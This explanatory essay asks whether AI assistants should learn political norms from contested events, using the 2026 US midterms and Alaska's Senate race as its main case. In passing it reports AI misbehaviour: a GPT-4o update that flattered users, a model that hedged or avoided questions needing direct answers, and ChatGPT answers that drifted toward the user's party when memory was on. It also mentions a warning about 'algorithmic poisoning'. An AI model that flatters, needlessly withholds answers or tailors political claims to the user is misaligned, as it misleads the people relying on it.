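# Should AI assistants learn political norms from elections and other contested events?

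## How election-time text reaches an assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Its developer then trains it further to be useful in conversation. The model learns political facts, such as who holds which office and how a recount works, and also how people think politicians and citizens ought to behave. Contested events are public events, such as elections, referendums and impeachments, that divide people politically and draw intense attention for a limited time. They add bursts of new writing to the text that models learn from. Some of this writing is hostile or false, and developers have to decide how much any of it should shape an assistant's answers, both during the event and in the years after it.

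### A question on election night

Late on the evening of the United States midterm elections of 3 November 2026, with counting still under way, a user in a state with a close Senate race might have asked an assistant in a single message who won, whether the count was fair, and whether the loser should concede. *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (Shearer, Lipka and Matsa, 2026) reports that 90% of American adults had heard about the results, and that most had looked for them.

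When a user asks "who won" on election night, the answer may not be settled, because news organisations project winners from partial counts and officials certify results days or weeks later. A good answer therefore gives the state of the count and the time it was reported.

The question "Was the count fair?" is harder because it mixes facts with a norm. Evidence can show whether observers were in the room or whether a machine broke down. Whether such things make a count unfair depends on procedural norms, the shared rules for running a contest whoever wins it. For example, officials count every valid ballot and treat both sides' ballots alike, and a losing candidate may go to court. Law fixes many of these rules, so an assistant can look them up. An assistant that replies "the state has certified the result" gives the correct procedural answer, but many readers will not consider the matter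 settled. In AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, only 34% of respondents had a high degree of trust in government certification of election results.

The last part of the message concerns a contested value, something people can disagree about even when they agree on the facts and the rules. No American law requires a candidate to concede. One voter may think a candidate who trails by two thousand votes owes the public a prompt concession, while another thinks the candidate owes supporters every recount the law allows. Both are appealing to a political norm, a standard for how people ought to act or speak in politics, and no statute or official can settle which of them is right.

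The user may be jubilant or furious, and so may the people who wrote what the assistant has read. Tone is part of how people argue, and it can change completely while their views stay the same.

Political writing seldom separates factual claims from judgements. An ordinary post might read, "They stopped counting at midnight, it's rigged, and he'd be a coward to concede." This combines a factual claim that may be false, an appeal to a rule about counting, a judgement about honour and an insult. A model trained to predict such posts learns from all of these together, and the prediction task doesn't mark the claim about midnight as something to check or the word "coward" as abuse.

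### How many people ask

Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 American adults from 12 to 18 October 2026. Eight per cent were using chatbots to find information about that year's elections. The share was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older ones, according to a local news account of the survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Among the users, 76% had looked for candidates' positions and 71% had checked something they had heard elsewhere. Forty per cent had gone well beyond matters of fact and asked for suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. Only 427 respondents were users, so the percentages for this group have a margin of error of 5.7 points either way.

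Other estimates are several times higher. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project, compares Pew's 8% with a figure of 40% from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center for adults who have used AI for election-related information. Question wording probably explains most of the gap. Pew asked about chatbots and one election, three weeks before voting day. A question about ever having used "AI" for anything to do with elections would cover earlier campaigns, and perhaps the AI summaries that now appear above many search results. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that six in ten American adults read those summaries, while 49% use chatbots.

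Results from other surveys also depend on the question. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 39% of Americans said they had used AI to understand politics "at least rarely", a threshold that one question in a year would meet. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), about 56% of adults said they never use chatbots for political information, which leaves up to 44% who sometimes do. In a May survey of registered voters reported in Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots. The lowest figure is from a 2025 Pew survey, covered in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, in which 1% of adults said they turn first to a chatbot for breaking news.

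These numbers can all be roughly right about the same population. The 1% is the closest match for a user on election night, since a result is breaking news, but it understates how many people read an AI-written answer that evening. In the same survey, 28% turned first to a search engine, which may put an AI summary at the top of the page.

### Four routes into an answer

Text about an event can influence an assistant's answer through pretraining, post-training, retrieval, or the conversation itself. These routes differ widely in how fast they work and how long their effects last.

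In pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer gathers an enormous collection of text and trains the model to predict each next word, or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the errors. The collection can include news stories, forum arguments and campaign pages. A claim that thousands of people repeated in the week of an election may appear there thousands of times, unless the developer removes the near-copies.

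A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. It falls before the model's release because the developer still has to train and test the model. The gap can vary widely, as two older models show. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with training data that mostly ended in September 2021, a gap of eighteen months. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, the gap was about two months. Text about an election therefore takes anything from a couple of months to more than a year to reach an assistant through training. Its influence then lasts as long as people use the model, since developers have no simple way to remove one passage's influence from the parameters. The original pages also remain available for training later models.

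Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant, using worked examples, ratings and rewards. Much of it relies on preference data, which are records of which of two or more answers a person or another model judged better. An election can affect these data even if they contain no text about it. Suppose a paid rater in November 2026 compares two answers about concession, one that urges the loser to give way and one that sets out the arguments. The rater's choice may reflect what seemed proper that week, and training will then push the model slightly in the same direction. Feedback from ordinary users can have the same effect. A disappointed voter who presses "thumbs down" on a correct report of the result has recorded a judgement about the answer, but one that is of little use for training.

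Post-training is usually a faster route than pretraining, because developers can repeat it after a model's release. It usually takes weeks or months, and occasionally less. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal. The updated model flattered users so noticeably that the company began to withdraw it within days. The effect of post-training lasts until a later update changes it. Developers can also use post-training to counteract the effects of pretraining. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which exposure to diverse viewpoints in post-training led models to summarise several positions instead of taking one. They also warn that a company may adjust a model without announcing it, so a user who asks the same question a month apart can get different answers and have no way of learning why.

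Retrieval means fetching current documents, usually by web search, for the model to read before it answers. It is the only way an assistant can find out for itself who is ahead on election night. An assistant that runs a search can read a page within minutes of its publication if the search system has already found it. The page affects only that answer or, at most, the rest of the conversation, because reading it doesn't change the model's parameters.

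Retrieval can be slower than that in practice. States United, an organisation concerned with American elections, studied ChatGPT and Google's AI search in *AI and Elections* (2026). It found that both were liable to omit candidates when asked who was running for an office. The lists were least complete for Arizona, where at least nine people had declared for governor and filings were still coming in. States United attributed the omissions to systems that learn from historical data and search only periodically.

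Assistants nevertheless rely heavily on the text they retrieve. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describes 151,872 election answers from seven AI products, with 1,571,181 citations, a little over ten per answer. Of the 3,481 links that States United counted in its own main round of tests, 41.5% led to state and local government sites, 12.3% to Wikipedia, and 7.6% to places such as Reddit and YouTube, where election offices and people spreading rumours about them can both post. So retrieved text can carry the event's norms and tone as well as its facts, and some people will try to exploit that. Democracy Works' *AI and Our Elections Trust Problem* (2026) relays a warning from researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology that AI models may be vulnerable to "algorithmic poisoning" before the midterms.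 Poisoning, in general, means planting text where a model will pick it up, in training data or search results.

Text reaches the model fastest through the conversation itself. The model immediately receives whatever the user types, including a false report of the result or a demand to agree that the other side cheated. It also receives the system prompt, default instructions that the developer places before the user's words and can rewrite in an afternoon. A message's influence used to end with the conversation, until OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory feature in 2024. Anthropic, Google and others later added similar features. Memory carries information about a user from one conversation to the next, so a remark made in August can affect answers in November and afterward, until the user or the company clears it.

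In the last four days before the midterms, the Algorithms+Elections Project tested whether ChatGPT's memory affects its answers to election questions. 160 users asked the same questions through their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers moved slightly towards the participant's own party. The researchers note that even with memory off, the model can often see the user's full name and approximate location. Two people who send the same question may therefore give the assistant quite different text to read.

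### Two questions in one

Because of these delays, an assistant has usually not been trained on the campaign it is answering questions about. On the night of 3 November 2026, no model had learned the election results in pretraining, because no text about them existed yet. Models could get the results only from retrieval and from users. They had learned about counting votes and conceding defeat from older text, including what people wrote about the presidential elections of 2020 and 2024. Later models will train on text from 2026, and some of them will answer questions during the 2028 presidential campaign.

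Whether assistants should learn political norms from contested events is two questions, one about conduct and one about training. The conduct question is how an assistant should treat the hostile, partial and fast-changing text that reaches it during the event. The training question is what developers should let later models learn from that text once the event is over. Fixing one problem may not fix the other. Better search can correct an out-of-date list of candidates within a day, but it would not fix a model that had learned in training to treat every close result as suspicious, because the model would treat results reported in the retrieved pages the same way. And a model trained only on calm, well-edited history could still repeat an accusation from a page it had just fetched.

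In training, the recency effect is the greater influence on a model of the text it was trained on last, which matters if that text comes from an election. Temporal weighting means giving training examples more or less influence according to their date. For example, a developer might give posts from the two weeks before and the two weeks after an election half the weight of posts from a quiet spring. Those four weeks would be the event window, the stated period around an event that a rule or study treats separately.

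The usual measures of conduct are slant and even-handedness. Slant is how far an answer favours one political side, on a stated scale. The Algorithms+Elections Project used a scale from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Even-handedness is how equally an assistant treats paired requests from opposite sides. If one user wants a speech urging a Democratic loser to concede and another wants one urging a Republican loser to concede, an even-handed assistant is equally willing to write both and writes them equally well, though each speech may lean heavily one way. An assistant that writes only one of them is not even-handed, even if it describes the election result neutrally.

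## The case for and against learning norms from heated moments

Whether a model should learn political norms from an election depends partly on how well people judge right and wrong during one. Philosophers and political theorists have argued about that for decades, mostly without machines in mind. Their positions are easier to compare when applied to a real dispute.

### A three-week dispute in Alaska

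In November 2026, Dan Sullivan, a two-term Republican senator from Alaska, ran for re-election against Mary Peltola, a Democrat and former congresswoman. Alaska uses ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates. If nobody has a majority of first choices, officials eliminate the weakest candidates and pass their votes to each voter's next choice. A second candidate named Dan Sullivan made the ballot more confusing.

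Percival (2026) reported in *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election* that ten days after the election, Peltola had 49.84% of first choices and the race was still open. The Associated Press declared her the winner on 17 November. The result was still unofficial, Hanson (2026) wrote in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate race*, and Sullivan had not conceded. A Justice Department lawsuit and criminal investigations put certification in doubt for a time, according to Stone (2026) in *Alaska certifies midterm election, starting the clock for challenges and recounts*, but the state certified the result on 23 November. Sullivan conceded the next day. Peltola won the certified count by 144,583 votes to 132,022, Hanson reported in *Dan Sullivan Concedes Alaska Senate Race While Citing Election Probes* (2026).

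Anyone following the race might have asked an assistant who won, whether the loser must concede, and whether Alaska's voting law is just.

### The case for discounting

The best-known account of which moral judgments deserve trust comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he looked for a reasonable method for settling conflicts of interest, beginning with what he called considered judgments, which people make in conditions favourable to judging well. Someone making a considered judgment has no reason to fear its consequences, gains nothing personally from it, and has looked into the facts and heard everyone concerned. The judgment must also be stable, meaning that competent people at other times and places decide similar cases the same way.

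Rawls kept the idea in section 9 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, he set aside judgments people make when they are scared or upset, or when they stand to gain or lose by the answer. He then compared the remaining judgments with general principles and revised one or the other until they agreed, a state he called reflective equilibrium.

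Rawls was writing about how a person should reason, but his filter suggests an argument about training data:

1. People judge right and wrong less reliably when they are frightened, upset or hoping to gain.
2. Much of the writing about an election during the event window comes from people in one of those states.
3. A model that trains on this writing becomes more likely to repeat the judgments in it.
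4. Developers should give less influence to judgments that they have reason to think less reliable.
5. Therefore developers should give less influence to the political norms that people express in the event window.

Evidence from elections doesn't clearly support the claim that strong feeling spoils judgment, though the claim sounds obvious and Rawls treated fear and partiality as recognised obstacles to justice without arguing the point. *Angry losers*, a study of partisan emotion, used realistic prompts to make people feel an electoral loss and found no effect on their anti-democratic attitudes. Losing voters may therefore write much more angrily without thinking any worse of democracy. This single null result counts against treating anger as proof of bad judgment, but it doesn't show that anger is harmless, because a survey prompt is milder than watching one's candidate lose. Only training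 experiments can show how far models repeat the judgments they read.

Deliberative polling offers more support. Organisers survey a random sample of voters, give them briefing material with arguments on both sides, and bring them together to talk in moderated groups and question experts. Then they repeat the survey. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) describes how 523 registered voters did this over a long weekend in a Dallas hotel in September 2019. Republicans and Democrats started at opposite extremes on 26 of the 47 proposals, and their average positions moved closer together on 20 of those 26. Some shifts reached 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the most hardline immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious plans for redistribution. The views of a control group of 844 people, who did not attend, hardly changed.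 An earlier paper on the same event (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) also reported large falls in participants' dislike of the other party.

Most of the change in policy views didn't last. Fishkin and colleagues combined the answers on the 26 proposals into a scale from 0, most liberal, to 10, most conservative. Participants averaged 4.14 before the weekend, 3.87 just after it and 4.05 the following July, after months of what the researchers call an extremely polarising and nasty campaign. When the researchers compared participants with the control group, the lasting effect on policy views seemed to disappear, though differences in voting behaviour remained a year later. They reply that the weekend was meant to find out what people think when the arguments are fresh, and that later backsliding doesn't undo the finding.

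The result supports discounting heated moments only indirectly. The same people expressed different views in the two settings, so a model trained on campaign-season text will probably learn different views from those its writers would express after a weekend of discussion. But we can't tell whether calm caused the difference, because the participants also had better information and met their opponents face to face, and the organisers didn't vary these things separately. Moving closer to the other party also doesn't make an opinion more correct.

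The people who organise a calm discussion also have some influence over its results. Votebeat's *Support for early voting, voter ID grows among Pennsylvanians* (2025) describes a deliberative poll on election law with nearly 200 voters. Republican support for at least eleven days of early voting rose from 43% to 57%, and Democratic support for requiring a photo ID that voters obtain with proof of citizenship rose from under half to 57%. These are large shifts on questions that usually split the parties. However, the organisers had developed the discussion prompts with the office of the Democratic speaker of the state House, who was sponsoring a bill with many of the same proposals. They also dropped the results on one proposal after reporters found errors in the briefing material.

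The date of a statement is a poor guide to how heated it is. The day after the midterms, an Arizona county official told his fellow Republicans that election denialism had to stop, according to News From The States' *Election denialism losing steam as Trump flip flops on accepting midterm results* (2026). A developer who halved the weight of everything from that week would discount his warning as much as the insults, and would leave a furious post from March at full weight.

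Some philosophers reject the filter. Rawls also excluded judgments that people make hesitantly, and Carl Knight objected that this can make distortion worse, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Someone with far-right commitments may feel a weak, uncertain pull towards equality, and the filter would discard the doubts that could have corrected their other views. Requiring confidence would also admit most election-night posts, because their writers are usually confident. David Lewis preferred to let in every opinion and sort them through reflection. That is sensible advice for a person, who can notice that two convictions conflict and give one up. Pretraining has no such step, so a developer who follows Lewis there relies on post-training to sort the opinions.

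Rawls's stability requirement may be a problem for those who want to discount judgments made during elections. He held that when competent people divide over similar cases, none of their judgments on those cases count as considered. Alaskans were divided over ranked-choice voting long before the 2026 campaign, so his test excludes their judgments of that law from a quiet April as well as those from election week. Shifting weight from the election-week judgments to the April ones would still leave the model training on judgments that fail the test.

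### The case for including

Some norms matter only when following them hurts, and an argument for including event text starts there:

1. Norms such as conceding defeat ask people to do something costly.
2. People show what such a norm requires, and how firmly they hold it, mainly when they have to bear the cost.
3. Candidates bear the cost of losing during the event window.
4. Therefore a model that learns little from event windows will learn little about these norms.

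*Political Parties and Loser's Consent in American Politics* notes that defeat ends careers and hopes of changing policy, yet every losing presidential candidate before Donald Trump acknowledged the loss, and from 1896 each did so in a public speech. A model could learn that much from any history book, but the elections of November 2026 added detail. Bernadette Wilson, the Republican candidate for governor of Alaska, conceded before the state had certified any results. In the state's Senate race, Sullivan said he would wait until officials had counted all the votes, as Gooding (2026) noted in *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*. In Florida, the Democrat Nicole Locklin announced six days after the election that she would not concede to the Republican congressman Mario Diaz-Balart. She called for a recount and said she wanted every ballot counted, according to Bustos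 (2026) in *Democrat Locklin will not concede to Diaz-Balart in FL-26 race*. A model that learned only that losers concede would not learn when they should do so, or that a candidate may wait for certification and still claim to be honouring the custom.

However, the same text also records people breaking the norm. Political Wire's *The Concession Call Is No Longer a Given* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that failing to concede may now be more frequent than ever. Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, what people commonly do, from injunctive norms, what people think others ought to do. The two can move in opposite directions, since refusals to concede and complaints about them may increase at the same time. A model that inferred what is proper from what is common would learn that refusing to concede is fine.

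What leaders say just after a loss seems to matter. *Good loser messages support democracy*, from the University of Gothenburg, describes three experiments in which voters on the losing side found less fault with a decision process when their own leaders reminded them of the rules of democracy. The decisions concerned policies such as a local ban on begging, so the effect may be different after an election. If it does carry over, strictly discounting what people say around an election would reduce the influence of some of the most useful political speech.

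Protest is a harder case for those who prefer to train models on calm text. In early 1965 officials in Alabama still kept most Black citizens off the electoral roll, largely through literacy tests and other procedures that looked lawful. On 7 March state troopers attacked people marching from Selma for the right to vote. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act that summer, and the marchers' demand is now the settled norm. A model trained mainly on the calm official prose of 1950s Alabama would have learned the old norm of excluding Black voters.

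However, people tend to remember the protests that turned out to be right. Many in the crowd that attacked the United States Capitol on 6 January 2021 also believed they were defending their votes, but they were acting on a false claim about the result. People were angry on both occasions, but the evidence for their grievances differed, so a developer can't use anger as a sign that a grievance is sound or unsound.

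The political theorist Chantal Mouffe objects to the ideal of calm agreement. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argued that conflict between political projects is permanent and that any apparent consensus excludes somebody. Her theory, called agonistic after the Greek word for a contest, holds that democracy should turn enemies who want to destroy each other into adversaries who fight over what liberty and equality require but accept each other's right to take part. On this view, a model that has learned to treat the midpoint as the reasonable position already favors one side of the conflict.

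Mouffe's distinction between adversaries and enemies also limits what her argument can justify. A voter who calls the winner's programme a disgrace is behaving as an adversary, but one who wants the other party's supporters to lose their votes is treating them as enemies. A developer can take Mouffe's argument seriously without letting an assistant learn that treating opponents as enemies is an acceptable norm.

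Discounting angry speech may also silence the people with the most at stake. Iris Marion Young argued in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000) that expecting dispassionate speech puts some speakers at a disadvantage, because listeners take calm for objectivity. Suppose poll workers wrongly turn a voter away and she posts about it within the hour. Her judgment fails Rawls's conditions because she is upset and has something to gain, but she knows more about what happened than a commentator who has never had trouble voting. In the 1951 paper, Rawls also required a competent judge to understand the interests in conflict sympathetically, from direct experience where possible. In her case, that requirement conflicts with his demand that a judge have nothing to gain.

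A related objection is that discounting favours the status quo. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) points out that taking no position implicitly helps the stronger side, and the same could be true of training weights. If a developer turns down the weeks in which people attack a voting rule most loudly, the model learns what normal politics looks like mostly from periods when few people challenged the rule. That is a real drawback, but unfiltered text is also skewed. Activists, campaigns and automated accounts can post far more than a voter turned away from one polling place, so giving the event window full weight wouldn't guarantee her much influence. Even if the window is discounted, her complaint may reach later text through a lawsuit or an official inquiry.

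### Learning the reasons without the verdicts

People who want AI assistants to learn from text from contested events mostly value its content, such as testimony, reasons and examples of a norm under pressure. Those who would give it less weight mostly distrust the judgments in it and the heated mood in which people make them. A developer could try to satisfy both groups by training the model to learn the facts, the range of views and the reasons people give, without adopting their tone or verdicts.

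Sullivan's concession shows how this might work in an easy case. According to Hanson, Sullivan accepted the certified result "out of respect for the people of Alaska and our democratic process" and said he trusted the open investigations to answer the remaining questions. His statement includes the fact that the result was certified, a reason for accepting it, and a judgment that he should accept it. A model can learn that a defeated senator gave this reason without learning that every losing candidate should concede at the same point.

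Most political language is harder to separate into fact and judgment. Philosophers call a word like "cruel" a thick concept because it describes and condemns at once, and election talk is full of such terms. To extract the fact from "they suppressed the vote", a developer has to find out what the county did and write something like "the county closed four polling places". The new wording drops the accusation of intent, which may be the main thing in dispute.

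Reasons are also difficult to separate from verdicts. No answer can include every reason anyone has given for refusing to concede, so somebody has to choose which to include, partly by judging which seem good. Some philosophers would rely on the verdicts instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy outlines Alice Baderin's proposal that theorists use the public's judgments about particular cases and ignore its theories, because judgments that don't derive from a principle can serve as an independent check on it. If most people felt that a candidate 12,000 votes behind should concede, she would count that as evidence even if few of them could say why.

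The most workable version teaches the model to treat verdicts as facts about the people who hold them. It can learn that 53.52% of Alaskan voters in the unofficial count chose to keep ranked-choice voting, that critics find the system confusing, and that some of them were furious. An assistant can report all of this without sharing the fury. Next-word prediction alone won't teach a model to separate reporting a verdict from sharing it, so developers would have to label or rewrite the text before training, or reward the model in post-training for attributing verdicts rather than asserting them. Both methods depend on raters, or on another model, with political leanings of their own. Loaded descriptions would probably be the hardest thing to remove, and tone the easiest.

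### Neutrality as a fallback

If the assistant learns some of the event's judgments anyway, a developer can still try to stop it from taking sides when it answers. Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no assistant can fully achieve it. The ideal promotes particular values, such as tolerance. A moderate answer still takes a position, and silence tends to help whoever is ahead. No one could confirm that an assistant had succeeded, either, since the consequences of an answer are uncertain and its designers' intentions are hard to know. Neutrality is also technically difficult because training data and human raters are biased and a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

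They still think neutrality is worth approximating, because it respects people's right to make up their own minds and is a sensible response to uncertainty about which view is best. They propose eight approximations. The table shows how each would apply if a user asked whether Sullivan should have conceded on 17 November, when the Associated Press called the race.

| Approximation | What the user gets | Main drawback |
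|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | Withholds information the user may need |
| Avoidance | An explanation of what a concession is | Can confuse users or carry a hidden slant |
| Reasonable pluralism | The main reasonable views, with reasons | Someone must decide what is reasonable, and weak claims can look as good as strong ones |
| Output transparency | One view, with a label saying that it is partisan | The label doesn't remove the view's influence |
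| Uniform neutrality | The same answer as every other user | Rules out useful personalisation |
| Reflective neutrality | An answer that leans the user's way | Reinforces the user's bias |
| System transparency | The usual answer, from a developer that publishes the model's known leanings | Users can know about a bias and still be swayed by it |
| Neutrality through diversity | A choice of assistants with different leanings | Contradictory answers, and room for unsafe systems |

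Some of these kinds of neutrality are incompatible. Fisher and colleagues write uniform neutrality as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), which means model M gives roughly the same answer to question x whether it has background information K or L about the user. Reflective neutrality requires the answer to change with the user's politics. In the Princeton test before the midterms, ChatGPT's answers moved slightly towards the user's own party when memory was on. That made them less uniform and more reflective, and a company could describe either kind of behaviour as neutral.

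Models can also give balanced answers to questions that don't need them. Fisher and colleagues tested several models of the time on statements from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they thought called for direct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set out competing viewpoints in 68.8% of cases and avoided the question in another 16.7%. These figures are approximate, because GPT-4o classified the answers and its labels matched those of human annotators only 75% of the time on a small sample.

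A more serious objection is that balance misleads when one side makes more false claims than the other. Metaxa and Engler doubt that neutrality benefits the public because, they argue, misinformation and echo chambers are more pervasive in right-aligned political discourse. They also cite research in which training models for truthfulness made the models' answers lean left. *LLM Civic Discourse*, a primer on the field, notes that some critics call neutrality an ill-posed and potentially harmful goal. For example, if one party makes twenty false claims about a vote count and the other makes five, an assistant that treats them alike by correcting five from each misinforms the user by leaving fifteen uncorrected.

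The reply is that neutrality requires equal standards, which can produce unequal results. An assistant can demand the same quality of evidence for every factual claim, report what it finds even if one party looks worse, and reserve balanced treatment for disagreements about values. An average difference between the parties also doesn't settle whether a particular claim is true. In November 2026, a Republican in Alaska and a Democrat in Florida both held off on conceding, and each had given reasons that an assistant could check.

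This seems right to me as a rule for clear-cut facts, but it works less well when people dispute the evidence itself.

Someone has to choose which sources count, and a reader who distrusts state certification will see that choice as the source of bias. The research on truthfulness can also be read in two ways. Accurate answers may happen to favour the left on the questions tested, or the data used to define truthfulness may already have leaned left.

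Politicians also use the word "neutrality" for their own ends. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* discusses a Trump administration order that limits federal purchases to AI models showing "ideological neutrality". The order's definition of ideological bias includes concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias. If a developer says exactly how its assistant should treat each kind of question, officials have less room to decide for themselves what neutrality means.

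### Answering the three Alaska questions

Who won is a factual question, so an assistant need not balance its answer, and discounting data from the event window would only make a later model worse at this history. On 14 November the right answer was that nobody had won yet. From the night of 17 November it was Peltola, on the Associated Press's unofficial call, and the certified result confirmed this on 23 November. During the event the assistant needs retrieval, because even the deadlines changed. On 18 November Hanson gave 30 November as the last day to seek a recount in the Senate race, but the state certified early and the deadline became 28 November. An assistant should mention the open investigations without implying that they leave the winner in doubt.

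Whether Sullivan had to concede is partly a matter of fact. No law required it, and he had few legal options. Gooding explained that Alaska pays for a recount only when the margin is within 20 votes or below 0.5%, and Peltola led by more than four percentage points. A model trained only on the older record would describe refusing to concede as rare, while one that learned uncritically from November 2026 might describe it as ordinary. A better answer describes the custom and the recent strain on it. It then gives the case for conceding once the outcome is clear, which reassures supporters and helps the winner prepare, and the case for waiting until officials have counted every ballot, so the user can decide between them. The law settles whether the certified winner takes office, so the assistant has no reason to offer two sides on that question.

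An assistant should treat the justice of Alaska's voting law as a question on which reasonable people disagree. Supporters say ranked-choice voting rewards politicians who reach beyond their party's base, Percival reported, while critics say it confuses voters and lets little-known candidates advance with minimal support. Alaskans adopted the system in 2020, narrowly kept it in 2024 and rejected repeal again in 2026, according to Lopez (2026), in *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice voting, top-four primaries*. Majority support is relevant to whether the law is just but doesn't prove that it is. The campaign also gave critics new evidence, because two candidates named Dan Sullivan appeared on one ballot. A model that ignored the campaign would miss that example. But if it adopted the judgments people made during the campaign, a month's irritation with Alaska's ballot might influence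 its answers to every later question about how people should vote.

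## How political talk changes around elections

The argument for discounting election-time text assumes that people write with more fear, anger and partisanship during elections. People's feelings about the parties, their public posts and their messages to an assistant can change by different amounts, and researchers have measured them separately.

### Party feeling over the electoral cycle

*Electoral Cycle Fluctuations in Partisanship* (Michelitch and Utych, 2018) tested whether people are more partisan near elections. It combined surveys of 464,171 people in 86 countries that asked whether respondents felt close to a political party, and recorded when each survey took place between one national election and the next. After allowing for fixed differences between countries, the predicted chance of feeling close to a party was about 54% near an election and 48% in the middle of the cycle.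 This difference is about as large as the one between men and women in the same data, with men more likely to feel close to a party. The rise near elections was larger in poorer countries and in places where parties have little local presence between campaigns.

People can feel close to a party without disliking the others. Hernández, Anduiza and Rico (2021), in *Affective polarization and the salience of elections*, measured affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own side than towards its opponents. Respondents rated each party from 0 to 10, and a person's score was the spread of those ratings:

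spread = √( Σ v(p) × (rating(p) − average rating)² )

Here v(p) is party p's share of the vote, and the average is also weighted by vote share. In a country with two equally popular parties, someone who rates them 9 and 3 has a score of 3, while someone who gives both a 6 has a score of 0.

Hernández and colleagues used 99 post-election surveys from 42 countries to compare people interviewed soon after voting day with people interviewed months later. They adjusted for traits, such as age and employment, that affect how easy someone is to reach. The predicted score fell from 2.50 just after an election to 2.06 about nine months later, a drop of 0.40 standard deviations. The decline was fastest at the start. People became cooler towards their favourite party and less hostile to the one they liked least. Since every interview took place after the vote, the study can't measure how much the campaign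 had raised animosity.

American surveys show much less movement. Fasching, Lelkes and colleagues analysed 66,000 interviews and found animosity about equally high before, during and after elections, according to Penn Almanac's *Political Polarization Between Americans Stays Consistent Before and After Elections*. *Uncommon and nonpartisan* reports that affective polarization moved by only one or two points from month to month. *Are there still limits* (2018) repeated a 2014 survey in 2017 and found no general increase, despite the hostile 2016 campaign in between.

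*Did the 2024 Election Change American Attitudes About Democracy?* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2024) used weekly surveys of about 1,000 people to study the 2024 presidential election. Affective polarization, support for political violence and support for breaking democratic norms were the same before and after the vote. But Republicans became much more likely to trust the outcome. Before the election, 13.8% expected it to reflect voters' preferences accurately, and after Donald Trump won, 63.2% thought it had. Among Democrats, the figure fell from 28% to 20%.

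Lelkes and Westwood worked on both this report and the study of 66,000 interviews, so the two null results are not fully independent. *Election Outcomes and Affective Polarization in the United States* (Phillips and Warner, 2026) used separate data from the American National Election Study, which interviews the same people before and after a presidential election. Across seven elections between 1996 and 2024, the losing side became 3.7 points less polarized on a 100-point scale, while the winning side hardly changed. The losing side's drop was mainly because they felt about five points colder towards their own party. Both sides felt only about 1.5 points colder towards each other. The survey used different rating scales before and after the election, but Phillips and Warner's checks suggest that this made the losing side's drop look smaller than it was.

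Elections therefore seem to raise partisan feeling modestly in most democracies and very little in the United States. This may be because American politicians campaign almost continuously, so voters have no calm period to return to. If so, a developer who gives less weight to American text from the weeks around an election would still be relying on text written when partisan feeling was almost as strong.

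### Hostility online

Public writing can become nastier even if average feelings stay the same, because people choose when to post. Two studies found that political talk on the discussion site Reddit became nastier in 2016. *Measuring Offensive Speech in Online Political Discourse* (2017) followed political discussions through 2015 and 2016 and found that they became more offensive as the general election campaign intensified. The researchers chose Reddit partly because its users write under pseudonyms and value free speech, so any rise in public incivility would be especially likely to appear there. *Online Political Discourse in the Trump Era* (2017) covered about a decade and found a substantial increase in incivility, overwhelmingly in Republican forums, beginning with the start of the general election campaign in July 2016.

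Events other than elections have similar effects. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) found spikes in toxic comments after the murder of George Floyd in May 2020, after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, and when users of one forum drove up the share price of the retailer GameStop. But by the study's measure, toxic comments never made up more than about 1.05% of a week's total.

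*Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues, 2024) covers the longest period, with about 500 million comments from eight platforms over 34 years, beginning with Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web. The researchers scored the comments with Perspective, a Google classifier that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic, and counted those above 0.6 as toxic. The share of toxic comments differed more between platforms than between decades. It was 8% in political discussion on Usenet between 1992 and 2005, and 7% in news discussion on Twitter between 2020 and 2022. For politics, it was 19% on the unmoderated site Voat and 4% in the channels they sampled on Telegram.

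*Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, by Avalle and colleagues, doesn't study elections, but its data suggest that conversations are more toxic when they are busy. It compares the busiest stretch of each conversation with the stretches just before and after it. In all but one of the datasets, the busiest stretch was more toxic than the one before. In political threads on Voat, for example, the median share of toxic comments rose from 15% to about 20%. An election starts many busy conversations at once, so it could raise toxicity for a few weeks even if the average over many years stays stable. It also brings more comments. If the number of comments triples and 8% are still toxic, a developer who collects that week's text gets three times as many toxic comments.

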